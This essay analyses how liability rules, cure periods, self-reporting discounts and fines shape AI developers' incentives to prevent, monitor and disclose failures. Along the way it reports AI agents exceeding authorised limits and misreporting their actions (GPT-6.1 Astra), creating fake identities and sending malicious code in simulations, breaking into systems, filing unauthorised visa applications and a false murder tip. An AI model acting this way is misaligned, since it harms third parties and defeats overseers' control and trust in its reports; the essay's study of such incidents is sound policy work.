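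Prevention now costs the developer $50 million ($20 million + $30 million). It costs society only $30 million, because rivals gain the $20 million that the developer loses. (This ignores whatever customers lose by waiting.) Prevention still saves $41.2 million, so society would benefit from it. But a developer under full liability, which has to pay for the whole harm, would release the model without prevention because it would save less than the $50 million it spent.

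A court could raise damages to $610 million, at which point prevention would break even for the developer. But the court would have to know how much profit the developer stood to lose to its rivals. If all developers had to take the same precaution before launching, this one would not lose the $20 million in profit to rivals, and prevention would cost it $30 million. It would then pay for prevention under full liability, but only if the rule covered the rivals its customers would switch to.

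How much harm the delay prevents also depends on the rivals' models that customers switch to. If those models are more dangerous, some of the harm the developer prevents will happen anyway, and if they are safer, the delay prevents more harm than the example includes.

A simple calculation like this can leave out some benefits of competition. In an earlier version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a second company to their model. The company whose product customers valued more always released it earlier than a monopolist would. Its program had more bugs at first, but customers got it sooner and received better support afterwards. As with the monopolist, this result is reassuring only when the people who get the program early are also the ones who suffer from its bugs.

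OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, made different choices about slowing down in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training work for two weeks and one large run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic defended its safeguards and said it saw no reason to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the difference could put the companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

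Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but its models had also misbehaved in tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer in OpenAI's position could reasonably fear that it would lose customers to a company with similar problems if it paused. OpenAI paused anyway, so that fear does not always stop a developer from pausing.

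### What can make a fix expensive

A fix can cost a developer much more than its engineers' time if the developer has to withdraw the model. Suppose the model earns $10 million in profit a day. After about 24 days off the market, the lost profit and the $15 million fix would together reach the $250 million at which prevention breaks even, without any court being involved.

The developer loses less if customers accept a substitute. If it returns to an earlier version and keeps 80% of its profit, it loses $2 million a day, and its losses would take almost four months to reach the same total. A company with several good models therefore has less reason to be careful with each of them than a company that depends on one.

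Fixes can also make a model worse. A new safeguard might slow it down or make it refuse harmless requests, and some customers may leave. This loss deters harm only if the developer could have avoided it by acting earlier. If preventing the incident would have required the same safeguard, the developer loses nothing by adding it late, and has had a faster model in the meantime.

The incident itself can drive customers away if they stop trusting the company. They have more reason to leave over a fault that could hurt them than over one that hurt somebody else. A business might stop using an agent that deletes its files but keep one that broke into a stranger's server, unless it worries about being blamed for the next break-in.

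### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled a planned release for safety reasons in September 2026. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had intended to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, shortly after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the new model was expected to be much better at working without human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do and one of whether it reported its actions accurately.

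The decision carried business risks for OpenAI. News of it came out the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for software developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. He describes the decision as "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI appears to have made it without being ordered to. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay to prevent harm.

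It is weaker evidence that the cost of fixing a model is enough to make a developer careful. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face break-in, Florida was already suing it, and it was preparing to sell shares. It may have feared damages, new laws or a failed share sale more than the work of correcting GPT-6.1 Astra after release. Its managers may also have wanted to avoid hurting people, which the formula leaves out. Jackson thinks many people working on AI believe it is dangerous, and he doubts that the company was merely seeking publicity.

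The delay probably also hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. It lost time and some of its lead over competitors, but it could still use much of the training it had paid for.

The faults Jain described would have bothered OpenAI's own customers, because a business doesn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back, even if the company ignored any harm to strangers.

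GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because some of its faults threatened people who had never chosen to use it. On the day news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had attacked targets in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. In these tests, it created fake identities to deceive programmers and sent malicious code to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently elsewhere. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the results concerning because the model also attacked targets that it had described as real.

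Jackson argues that rivals might respond to OpenAI's delay by rushing out their own models. One cancelled release isn't enough evidence to tell how common that is. Outsiders heard about GPT-6.1 Astra's test results because OpenAI decided not to release the model and explained why. A company that releases a model despite similar results has much less reason to talk about them.

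## Do the rules encourage developers to fix and report failures, or to hide them?

A developer that finds a fault in its model can repair it with or without telling people. Either choice can create evidence for a lawsuit. American law protects the repair better than the announcement, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to fix the model and say nothing.

### Using a repair as evidence

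Suppose a chatbot tells a customer to combine two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed, and the developer adds a filter the next day. The customer's lawyer would want to tell the jury about the filter because it suggests that the developer could have added it earlier. In American federal courts, Rule 407 usually prevents this. Its current text, in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, bars using a later safety measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. The lawyer can still use the filter as evidence for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the developer that no filter could have caught the advice.

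According to the advisory committee's note in Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2010), the rule follows older cases that refused to treat a repair as an admission of fault, because a careful company may also improve its product after an accident. The committee found a second reason more persuasive, which was that courts should not discourage people from making things safer.

California's supreme court doubted that large manufacturers need this encouragement. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), it held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict liability claims over defective products. The court reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep a jury from hearing about a repair.

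The court's reasoning applies to the chatbot. Suppose the customer is asking for $10 million, and evidence of the filter would raise her chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Adding the filter would cost the developer $1 million in expected damages (0.10 × $10 million). But if the unfiltered chatbot poisoned another customer, who brought a similar claim, the developer would expect to lose another $5 million (0.50 × $10 million), so it would add the filter with or without Rule 407. The rule matters more when the developer doesn't expect the next victim to sue, perhaps because nobody could trace the harm to its model.

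Jurors may also give a company credit for a repair. Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes experiments by Chao and Santos in which evidence of a repair could help injured people win but also lower their damages. If the award to the poisoned customer fell from $10 million to $8 million, the developer's expected damages would drop from $5 million to $4.8 million (0.60 × $8 million), even though it would be more likely to lose.

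Rule 407 does not define a safety measure, and McQuillan (2023) argues in *Limiting Limited Liability* that courts have reached different results because of this gap. Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but admit the investigation that led to it. A jury might therefore never learn that a developer retrained its model, but could read the internal report on what was wrong with the old one.

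Texas protects announcements even less. Under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*, a customer can't use a manufacturer's repair to prove a defect, but can use the manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about the defect. A carmaker has to write to owners anyway, because they must bring their cars in for repair. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace it without telling anyone, which avoids creating that evidence.

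### Sixty days to put it right

Some laws excuse a violation if the company fixes it in time. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing or deploying an AI system with the intention of encouraging self-harm or crime, or of unlawfully discriminating. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and he must first notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation. He can't sue if the company fixes it in that time, sends him evidence and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000, or $80,000 to $200,000 if the violation couldn't be fixed.

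A company that expects a notice from Texas can wait for it, make the repair and pay nothing for the original violation. Its only cost is the repair, which is rarely enough to make prevention worthwhile. Similarly, if a parking warden had to ask drivers to move before writing a ticket, they would move when asked but have no reason to look for a legal space first.

A cure period makes more sense for a company that didn't know it was breaking the law, especially if the harm is small and easy to reverse. It therefore suits a missing form better than a chatbot that someone designed to encourage self-harm. Curing a violation blocks only the attorney general's case under this Act, and an injured person can still sue under ordinary liability law.

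The same Act gives companies a reason to look for problems. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including tests in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave. A company that substantially follows a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review. Neither defence requires the company to tell the public what it found.

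### Updates under the EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Liability is strict, but an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. Suppose a health assistant gives safe advice when a patient buys it in January, but an update in June makes it recommend double doses of a medicine. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the January version was safe. It would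 also be liable if the dangerous advice came from a security flaw that it should have patched but didn't.

European courts can consider a repair more freely than American federal courts. When deciding whether a product was defective, they take account of a recall or other safety measure by the manufacturer. However, a better version released later does not on its own prove that the old one was defective. Because courts can consider a recall, a manufacturer may be slightly more nervous about issuing one, but leaving a known defect in place exposes it to liability for every later injury.

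The directive gives a manufacturer less to gain by hiding its records. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. But a court can't order a manufacturer to hand over records it never made.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, including death, injury and some damage to private property and data. So Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of rebuilding its machines.

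### Harm that happened during training

Some violations are complete before a model has any users. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider a developer that trains a model on copyrighted works without permission and later tries to remove their influence. They argue that the developer is still liable even if the corrected model behaves exactly like one never trained on the works, because the developer broke the law when it copied them. Removing the works' influence may reduce the penalty.

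They also argue that the trained model may itself count as a copy if someone could extract the works from it, even when a filter stops ordinary users from doing so. They add that the developer may have broken a licence or a website's terms, regardless of what copyright law allows. In their view, a court might therefore take the developer's profits or, in some cases, act against the model itself.

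Their argument assumes that training without permission infringes copyright, which is far from settled. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that building a library of pirated books was not. He also wrote that Anthropic's later purchase of books it had pirated would not absolve the company, but might reduce the damages. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. The ruling contradicts much of their assumption but supports their claim that a later correction cannot undo an earlier violation.

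Ordinary accident law works the same way. Adding a filter on Tuesday doesn't cancel a developer's liability for a poisoning on Monday. This preserves the deterrent that a cure period removes, because the developer can't count on a cheap repair to escape liability.

### When a company would rather not know

Many failures are discovered only because the company that caused them looked for them. Jennifer Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that raising the fines companies face for their employees' crimes can give them a reason to monitor employees less. Monitoring prevents some crimes because employees worry about being caught, but it also uncovers crimes that the authorities would have missed, and the company is fined for those. Higher fines discourage monitoring when it adds more in fines than it prevents.

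The same could happen to an AI developer. Suppose its agents break into other people's computers ten times a year, and investigators trace only one of those break-ins to the company. Monitoring the agents' logs would cost $2 million a year and let staff stop four of the break-ins, but the records would help investigators trace three of the other six. Monitoring would therefore prevent 40% of the break-ins but triple the company's fines. The extra fines would total $2 million if the fine for each traced break-in were $1 million, and $20 million if it were $10 million.

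The result depends on how much harm monitoring prevents. If staff stopped nine of the ten break-ins and investigators traced the tenth, the company would pay one fine, the same as before. AI agents may be easier to stop than dishonest employees, since a company can read everything an agent writes and shut it down within minutes. For example, OpenAI's current monitors might have raised the alarm in time to prevent the Hugging Face breach.

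In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan sees a similar problem with lawsuits against developers of the most capable models. A developer that tests its model for a danger can use the tests to show it was careful. But the results might also help a victim prove the model caused the harm. If the results show the developer knew about the risk, a jury might also award punitive damages.

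Makers of cars and chemicals have the same reason to avoid looking for problems, but regulators can require them to test their products and report the results. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face much less pressure of this kind. He finds this especially worrying because much of the expertise about these models is inside the companies that build them. If those companies stop investigating a risk, few outsiders can take over.

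A developer can also avoid creating evidence by publishing a model for anyone to download. If criminals use a model on the developer's own computers to attack a hospital, the developer's logs may show what they did. If they use a downloaded copy, the hospital may never find out which model it was. The developer also can't watch for attacks or withdraw downloaded copies, so this kind of release is more dangerous, yet it may expose the developer to fewer lawsuits.

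Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly solve this. A victim would no longer have to prove what the developer knew, but evidence that the developer knew about a danger could still increase the damages. Strict liability also gives developers more reason to hide which model caused the harm, because they can no longer avoid paying by showing that they were careful. Under negligence, a developer that chose the riskier release would at least have to worry that a jury would find the choice careless.

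Lawsuits also bring information out. Under negligence, a victim has to show what the company did wrong, so the victim's lawyers have reason to look for internal warnings and rushed decisions. Ramakrishnan cites the lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had used ChatGPT. The suit alleges that OpenAI hurried a model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. So liability can discourage a company from writing things down, but it can also help outsiders obtain what the company did write.

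### Making it cheaper to confess

One solution is to fine companies less when they report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proposed setting the penalty for those who confess at about what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. A company with a one in ten chance of a $10 million fine would pay about $1 million if it confessed, so it would have no financial reason to hide the violation. Deterrence stays the same because a violation still costs $1 million on average. The authorities also don't have to investigate companies that have confessed.

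This discount can also solve the problem that Arlen identified. The table returns to the developer whose agents commit ten break-ins a year.

| What the developer does | Break-ins | Break-ins it pays for | Total if the fine is $1 million | Total if the fine is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't monitor | 10 | 1 | $1 million | $10 million |
| Monitors, with no discount for reporting | 6 | 3 | $5 million | $32 million |
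| Monitors and reports everything for a tenth of the fine | 6 | 6 | $2.6 million | $8 million |

*The totals include the $2 million cost of monitoring.*

Raising the fine from $1 million to $10 million makes monitoring less attractive without the discount, but makes it the cheapest choice with the discount.

The discount has to be large enough to reward monitoring as well as confessing. Once the developer monitors its agents, investigators can trace half of the remaining break-ins, so it would expect to pay $5 million for each one it kept quiet about. A penalty slightly below $5 million would therefore make it confess. But six confessions would cost almost $30 million, and the developer would have been better off if it had never monitored its agents. The authorities need to base the discount on the one in ten chance of catching a company that doesn't monitor.

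The law could instead make developers pay more when they conceal failures. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer loses a lawsuit over an incident that it did not discover and disclose. The extra damages could also apply when the developer did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, so that developers could not avoid them by remaining ignorant. He makes a similar suggestion for developers that fail to hire independent experts to investigate their risks.

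Extra damages would have to be very high if few incidents come to light. Under Shavell's formula for untraced incidents, if the chance of discovery were one in ten, total damages would have to be ten times the harm. Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate risks in advance, and regulators or independent experts to check that they do.

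### Evidence from polluters

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days and, in most cases, corrects it within 60 days. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and it doesn't reduce fines for repeated violations or those that caused serious harm. The company must also come forward before the agency finds the problem, whereas a company covered by the Texas rule can wait for a notice from the state.

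*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) found that facilities that reported violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance, and that regulators shifted their attention away from them. The self-reporting program may not explain all of the improvement, since managers who volunteer a report may already have decided to improve.

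*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the typical violation companies reported under the policy was minor, often a failure to keep or submit records. A similar discount for AI developers might produce many reports of small mistakes and few of dangerous ones. The agency could also send inspectors to a factory, so companies that stayed silent risked being caught. A developer that runs its tests on private computers has less reason to expect an inspection.

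### What AI companies reported in 2026

California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to Xinhua. The figures alone don't show whether OpenAI left out the least serious ones.

California's Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He writes that the company answered his subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He then used the company's admission about the 80 incidents as evidence that it endangers the public. Another developer might decide to give investigators as little as possible.

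The civil penalties alone gave OpenAI little reason to hide failures. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the 53 incidents that OpenAI had not made public would add only $265,000 in penalties for the two defendants (53 × $2,500 × 2). OpenAI had more to fear from private lawsuits, lost customers and new restrictions on its research.

Anthropic reported several incidents months after they happened. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system during a test of its hacking abilities. Later, an Anthropic model filled in American visa applications and sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The dates come from SecurityWeek; Curi, Caputo and Fried's *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026); Wilson's *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (2026); and CBS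 News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in during a test | January | August | September, to the public |
| False murder tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October, to the police |
| 20 visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October, to the State Department |

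The police heard about the false tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time, and reported it within about two weeks of finding it. Better monitoring would therefore have sped up the report more than a stricter deadline for reporting known incidents.

The January break-in shows that a company can miss an incident even when it is looking for one. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three other incidents, which it disclosed in July, but it had overlooked a separate batch of transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, it found that batch while collecting material for METR, which was investigating the incidents. This is only one case, but it supports Ramakrishnan's suggestion that developers should employ outside investigators.

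Neither the visa applications nor the tip appears to have hurt anyone. The State Department did not process the applications, and the tip ended up in a spam folder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these and similar incidents as having "minimal real-world impact". The company did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but leaving out such details makes it harder for outsiders to check the company's account.

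The White House responded on 9 October by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, said the process was "not optional". *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the closest the Trump administration had come to requiring anything of AI developers. But Curi and colleagues point out that the statement specified no penalty. Companies might still fear one because, according to Kahn, the administration had previously implied it could restrict the release of their products if they did not cooperate with its voluntary measures.

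A company can disclose an incident only after finding it. If the White House punished late disclosure but not poor monitoring, a company could reduce its risk of punishment by reading fewer logs. The statement tells companies to adopt safeguards against a repeat, but that also applies only after they have found a failure.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. However, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Losing control of an agent that breaks into a server or files a false police tip would not count if no one was hurt.

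*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies should have to disclose severe incidents, and could report less serious ones voluntarily to an anonymous government database. The proposal is based on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for pilots and other aviation workers. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty if a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days. The reports let other pilots learn from a near miss before anyone gets hurt.

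Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots might have flown too low on a given day, but Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Even if a report left out the developer's name, many readers could probably guess whose agent had applied for 20 visas.

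## Do fines make companies safer?

In theory, a company will spend money to prevent an accident if it expects a large enough fine for one. Researchers have looked for this effect in records of pollution, workplace injuries and financial fraud. Reviews that combine many studies have found only weak evidence that punishment deters companies. Yet in two detailed studies of American regulators, a single fine, or a press release about one, led other companies to break the rules much less often.

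### What the reviews found

For *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), Simpson, Rorie and colleagues searched 41 databases and other sources for studies of how the law affects corporate crime, then grouped the studies by approach. One group covered punitive sanctions, including fines, arrests and the likelihood of prosecution. Another covered regulatory policy, including inspections and the resources of the agencies that carry them out. A further group covered several approaches together.

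Some studies gave a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A positive correlation here means that companies under more legal pressure broke the law less. Other studies gave the difference between two groups of companies in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The table shows the averages for studies that compared companies without following them over time.

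| Approach | Measure | Results combined | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | Correlation | 10 | 0.083 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punishment alone | Difference between groups | 5 | 0.204 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy | Correlation | 18 | −0.061 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Regulatory policy | Difference between groups | 8 | 0.871 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Several approaches together | Correlation | 6 | 0.114 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

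The intervals for punishment alone include zero on both measures, so the studies can't rule out that it had no effect. Regulatory policy had a large effect on one measure and no clear effect on the other. Simpson and colleagues wrote in their conclusions that none of the effects of regulatory policy on companies was statistically significant, which contradicts their own figure of 0.871.

Two years later, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 80 results from 58 studies in *What Works?* (2016). This time they reported that regulatory policy was the only single approach that significantly deterred companies, though not in every type of study. Combinations of approaches deterred both companies and individuals more consistently. They recommended regular inspections with some cooperation or education, and thought a mixture of measures would probably work best.

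The advantage of a mixture is uncertain. In the 2014 review, the correlation was 0.114 for several approaches together and 0.083 for punishment alone. That difference is small enough that it could easily be due to chance, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Squaring the correlations shows that the mixture accounts for 1.3% of the variation between companies and punishment alone accounts for 0.7%.

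The evidence also doesn't show that punishment fails. CrimeSolutions' *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a page on a US Justice Department website, rates these strategies "Ineffective" because Simpson and colleagues found no significant effect on companies. But the estimated range for punishment's effect runs from slightly harmful to moderately useful, so "unproven" would be a fairer rating.

Most of the averages in the 2014 review rest on fewer than ten studies, and many of those studies were weak. Where Simpson and colleagues could compare designs, they found more deterrence in studies of punishment that weren't experiments or that didn't adjust for other differences between companies. Some studies measured only what people said they would do. The review also groups fines with arrests as punitive sanctions. A later handbook chapter with the same title, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), separates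 them and finds some support for fines, but apparently only in the short term and only when they are very high.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist whose definition of corporate crime the reviewers had used, found their conclusions credible given the limited data. His main objection was that they counted crimes. In *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), he argues that policy makers care more about deaths and injuries than about obedience to safety law for its own sake, so a review should also draw on studies of accidents. The same problem could arise with AI, where a fine for failing to file a safety report might lead companies to file more reports without preventing any break-ins.

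Braithwaite also pointed out that the reviews don't show which mixture of punishment and persuasion works. Some of the reviewers, Rorie, Alper and colleagues, later raised a more basic problem in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity* (2018). They used their own data to show that it is risky to average studies of something as loosely defined as corporate crime. An average over price-fixing, pollution and unsafe factories may not be accurate for any of them.

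### One fine and 217 paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied a single industry instead, following 217 American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to measure its water discharges and report them every month, so regulators learned of violations even without an inspection. The mills committed 423 violations in those nine years, but the authorities imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000.

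In the year after a mill was fined, violations fell by about two thirds across the state. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. Shimshack and Ward argue that managers don't know how strict their regulator is and learn from what happens to their neighbours. In the second year the reduction was 27%, though that estimate is less certain. An extra inspection also reduced violations, but by much less than a fine, and formal warnings had no detectable effect.

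Spread over all the violations, the fines came to about $2,700 each (24 × $48,000 ÷ 423), close to the $2,500 that California is seeking for each of OpenAI's violations. That amount is unlikely to have changed a large mill's decisions. Mills probably responded more to the news that the regulator was willing to fine anyone than to the size of the fines. The study supports this, because raising a fine by 1% reduced violations by only 0.11%. At that rate, doubling a fine would reduce them by about 7%.

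The effect is less dramatic in absolute numbers. The study covered 23 regulatory authorities, so each dealt with about two violations a year on average. A two-thirds reduction would prevent one or two of them.

The effect of a fine is hard to measure because regulators don't choose whom to fine at random. If they mostly fine the dirtiest mills, fines will seem to go with more pollution. Shimshack and Ward therefore adjusted for each mill's usual record and looked at how violations changed over time.

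Inspections posed a further problem, because an inspector may visit a mill that seems likely to be breaking the rules that month. So Shimshack and Ward used the rate of inspections at other mills in the same state, which shows how active the inspectors were but shouldn't depend on what this particular mill was doing. Without the adjustments, mills that had received a formal warning seemed significantly more likely to break the limits in the following year, but the difference was no longer significant once the adjustments were included.

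A mill could also have reacted to a fine by lying in its monthly reports. If it had, it would probably have reported more violations when an inspector was there to check. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference.

The study's method can't fully rule out that a fine was part of a wider crackdown. If a new head of a state agency fined one mill and called the managers of all the others, those mills might improve because of the calls, but the improvement would appear in the study as an effect of the fine.

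### Two similar fines, one press release

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied something closer to an experiment. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, adopted a national rule for publicising its inspections. If the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press.

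A factory fined $39,000 is probably very similar to one fined $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the newspaper, because its fine was above OSHA's cutoff for publicity. According to Johnson's 2017 draft, OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so companies couldn't try to stay just below it. Johnson compared what happened next at other workplaces near factories fined just above or just below the cutoff. Since the factories were so alike, any difference between their neighbours most likely came from the publicity.

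According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, other companies within about three miles had 73% fewer violations after a press release. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Workers at these companies also suffered fewer injuries, which partly answers Braithwaite's objection. In slides from 2022, Johnson reported that the improvement reached workplaces in the same industry up to 50 kilometres away.

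It is less clear whether the publicised factory itself improved. Johnson (2014), an early draft, found signs that it did, but the sample was small and most estimates were not statistically significant.

The penalties on either side of the cutoff were almost equal, so Johnson's study measures the effect of publicity, not of the fines. The publicity improved safety only where unions were strong, probably because unions helped workers who read about a dangerous factory get safer conditions or higher pay from their own employers.

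This weakens the hope that bad publicity will make AI developers careful. Workplace safety violations endanger a company's own workers, who can bargain with it. Hugging Face's engineers don't work for OpenAI, so they can't strike there. OpenAI's own researchers could, and they are hard to replace, but they would be striking mainly for other people's benefit.

### Why the reviews and the studies disagree

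A fine that works very well can seem useless if it also deters the companies that researchers use for comparison. Suppose ten mills each have a 12% chance of breaking the rules in a given year. The state fines one of them, and the chance falls to 4% at all ten. A researcher who compares the fined mill with the other nine will find no difference, even though the fine prevented two thirds of the violations.

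Most of the results in the 2014 review came from comparisons at a single point in time, which can easily miss an effect of this kind. These comparisons also make it hard to separate the effect of punishment from the reasons for it, since environmental agencies visit bad polluters more often. This might explain why more regulation was associated with slightly more crime in one row of the table.

Another possible explanation is that journals prefer to publish striking results. Simpson and colleagues checked for this and found no consistent pattern. In seven of the nine groups of studies they could compare, the unpublished studies found more deterrence than the published ones.

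Conditions in the two studies also favoured deterrence. The mills reported their discharges every month, and OSHA publicised violations that its inspectors had already documented. The companies that improved were near the punished companies or under the same regulator, so they had good reason to think they might be next. Many of the punishments in the reviews may have lacked one or both of these conditions.

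AI developers easily meet the second condition, because a few companies supply most of the models in use and all of them would hear about a fine within hours. But they don't meet the first. Nothing automatically records how often their agents break into other computers, and a regulator can't build a reputation for fining violations it never hears about. Even Anthropic, searching its own records, didn't find a January break-in until August.

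### When a scandal costs more than the fine

A fine may be only a small part of what a company loses when its wrongdoing comes out. Researchers estimate the rest from share prices. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 5% of its value on the day a regulator announces a $50 million fine, while the rest of the market stays level. Its shareholders have lost $500 million, and the fine accounts for only $50 million. The remaining $450 million roughly measures the profits investors expect the company to lose because other people trust it less.

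Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misrepresenting their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. Damage to their reputations cost them more than 7.5 times as much, or over $176 million, through an expected drop in sales and higher costs of borrowing and making contracts.

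Britain offers a cleaner test because its financial regulators announced each case publicly only once, with full details of the penalty. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) found that companies' reputational losses were nearly nine times the fine when they had wronged their customers or investors, but that there was no such loss when the victims were third parties. In a 2011 draft, Armour and colleagues found weak evidence that share prices rose slightly after fines for harming third parties.

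Polluters have a similar advantage. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value after breaking environmental law, but only about as much as they had to pay in legal penalties. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and with more recent data, and found no significant loss of reputation in either case.

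These results fit Shavell's prediction that customers won't punish a company for harming strangers. When a paper mill pollutes a river, its paper is as good as before, and investors seem to expect customers to keep buying it.

By this reasoning, OpenAI should have lost little from the break-in at Hugging Face, because the victim was a third party. Nobody can check this with share prices, because OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded at the time. The comparison with a paper mill is imperfect, because an agent that escapes its developer's controls might also escape a customer's controls.

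A fine can be smaller if an incident also damages the developer's reputation. In the earlier example, a developer would spend $20 million on better isolation if an incident would cost it at least $250 million, including $15 million to fix the model. If the victims were customers and the developer lost reputation worth nine times the fine, a fine of $23.5 million would be enough ($23.5 million + $211.5 million + $15 million). If the victims were strangers and the developer's reputation did not suffer, the fine would have to be $235 million. The ratio of nine is only an average from British finance, but any loss of reputation would reduce the fine needed. In a column for VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo argue that penalties should be much greater when a company harms third parties.

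### What the new AI laws allow

American laws written for AI developers cap fines far below $235 million per violation. California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

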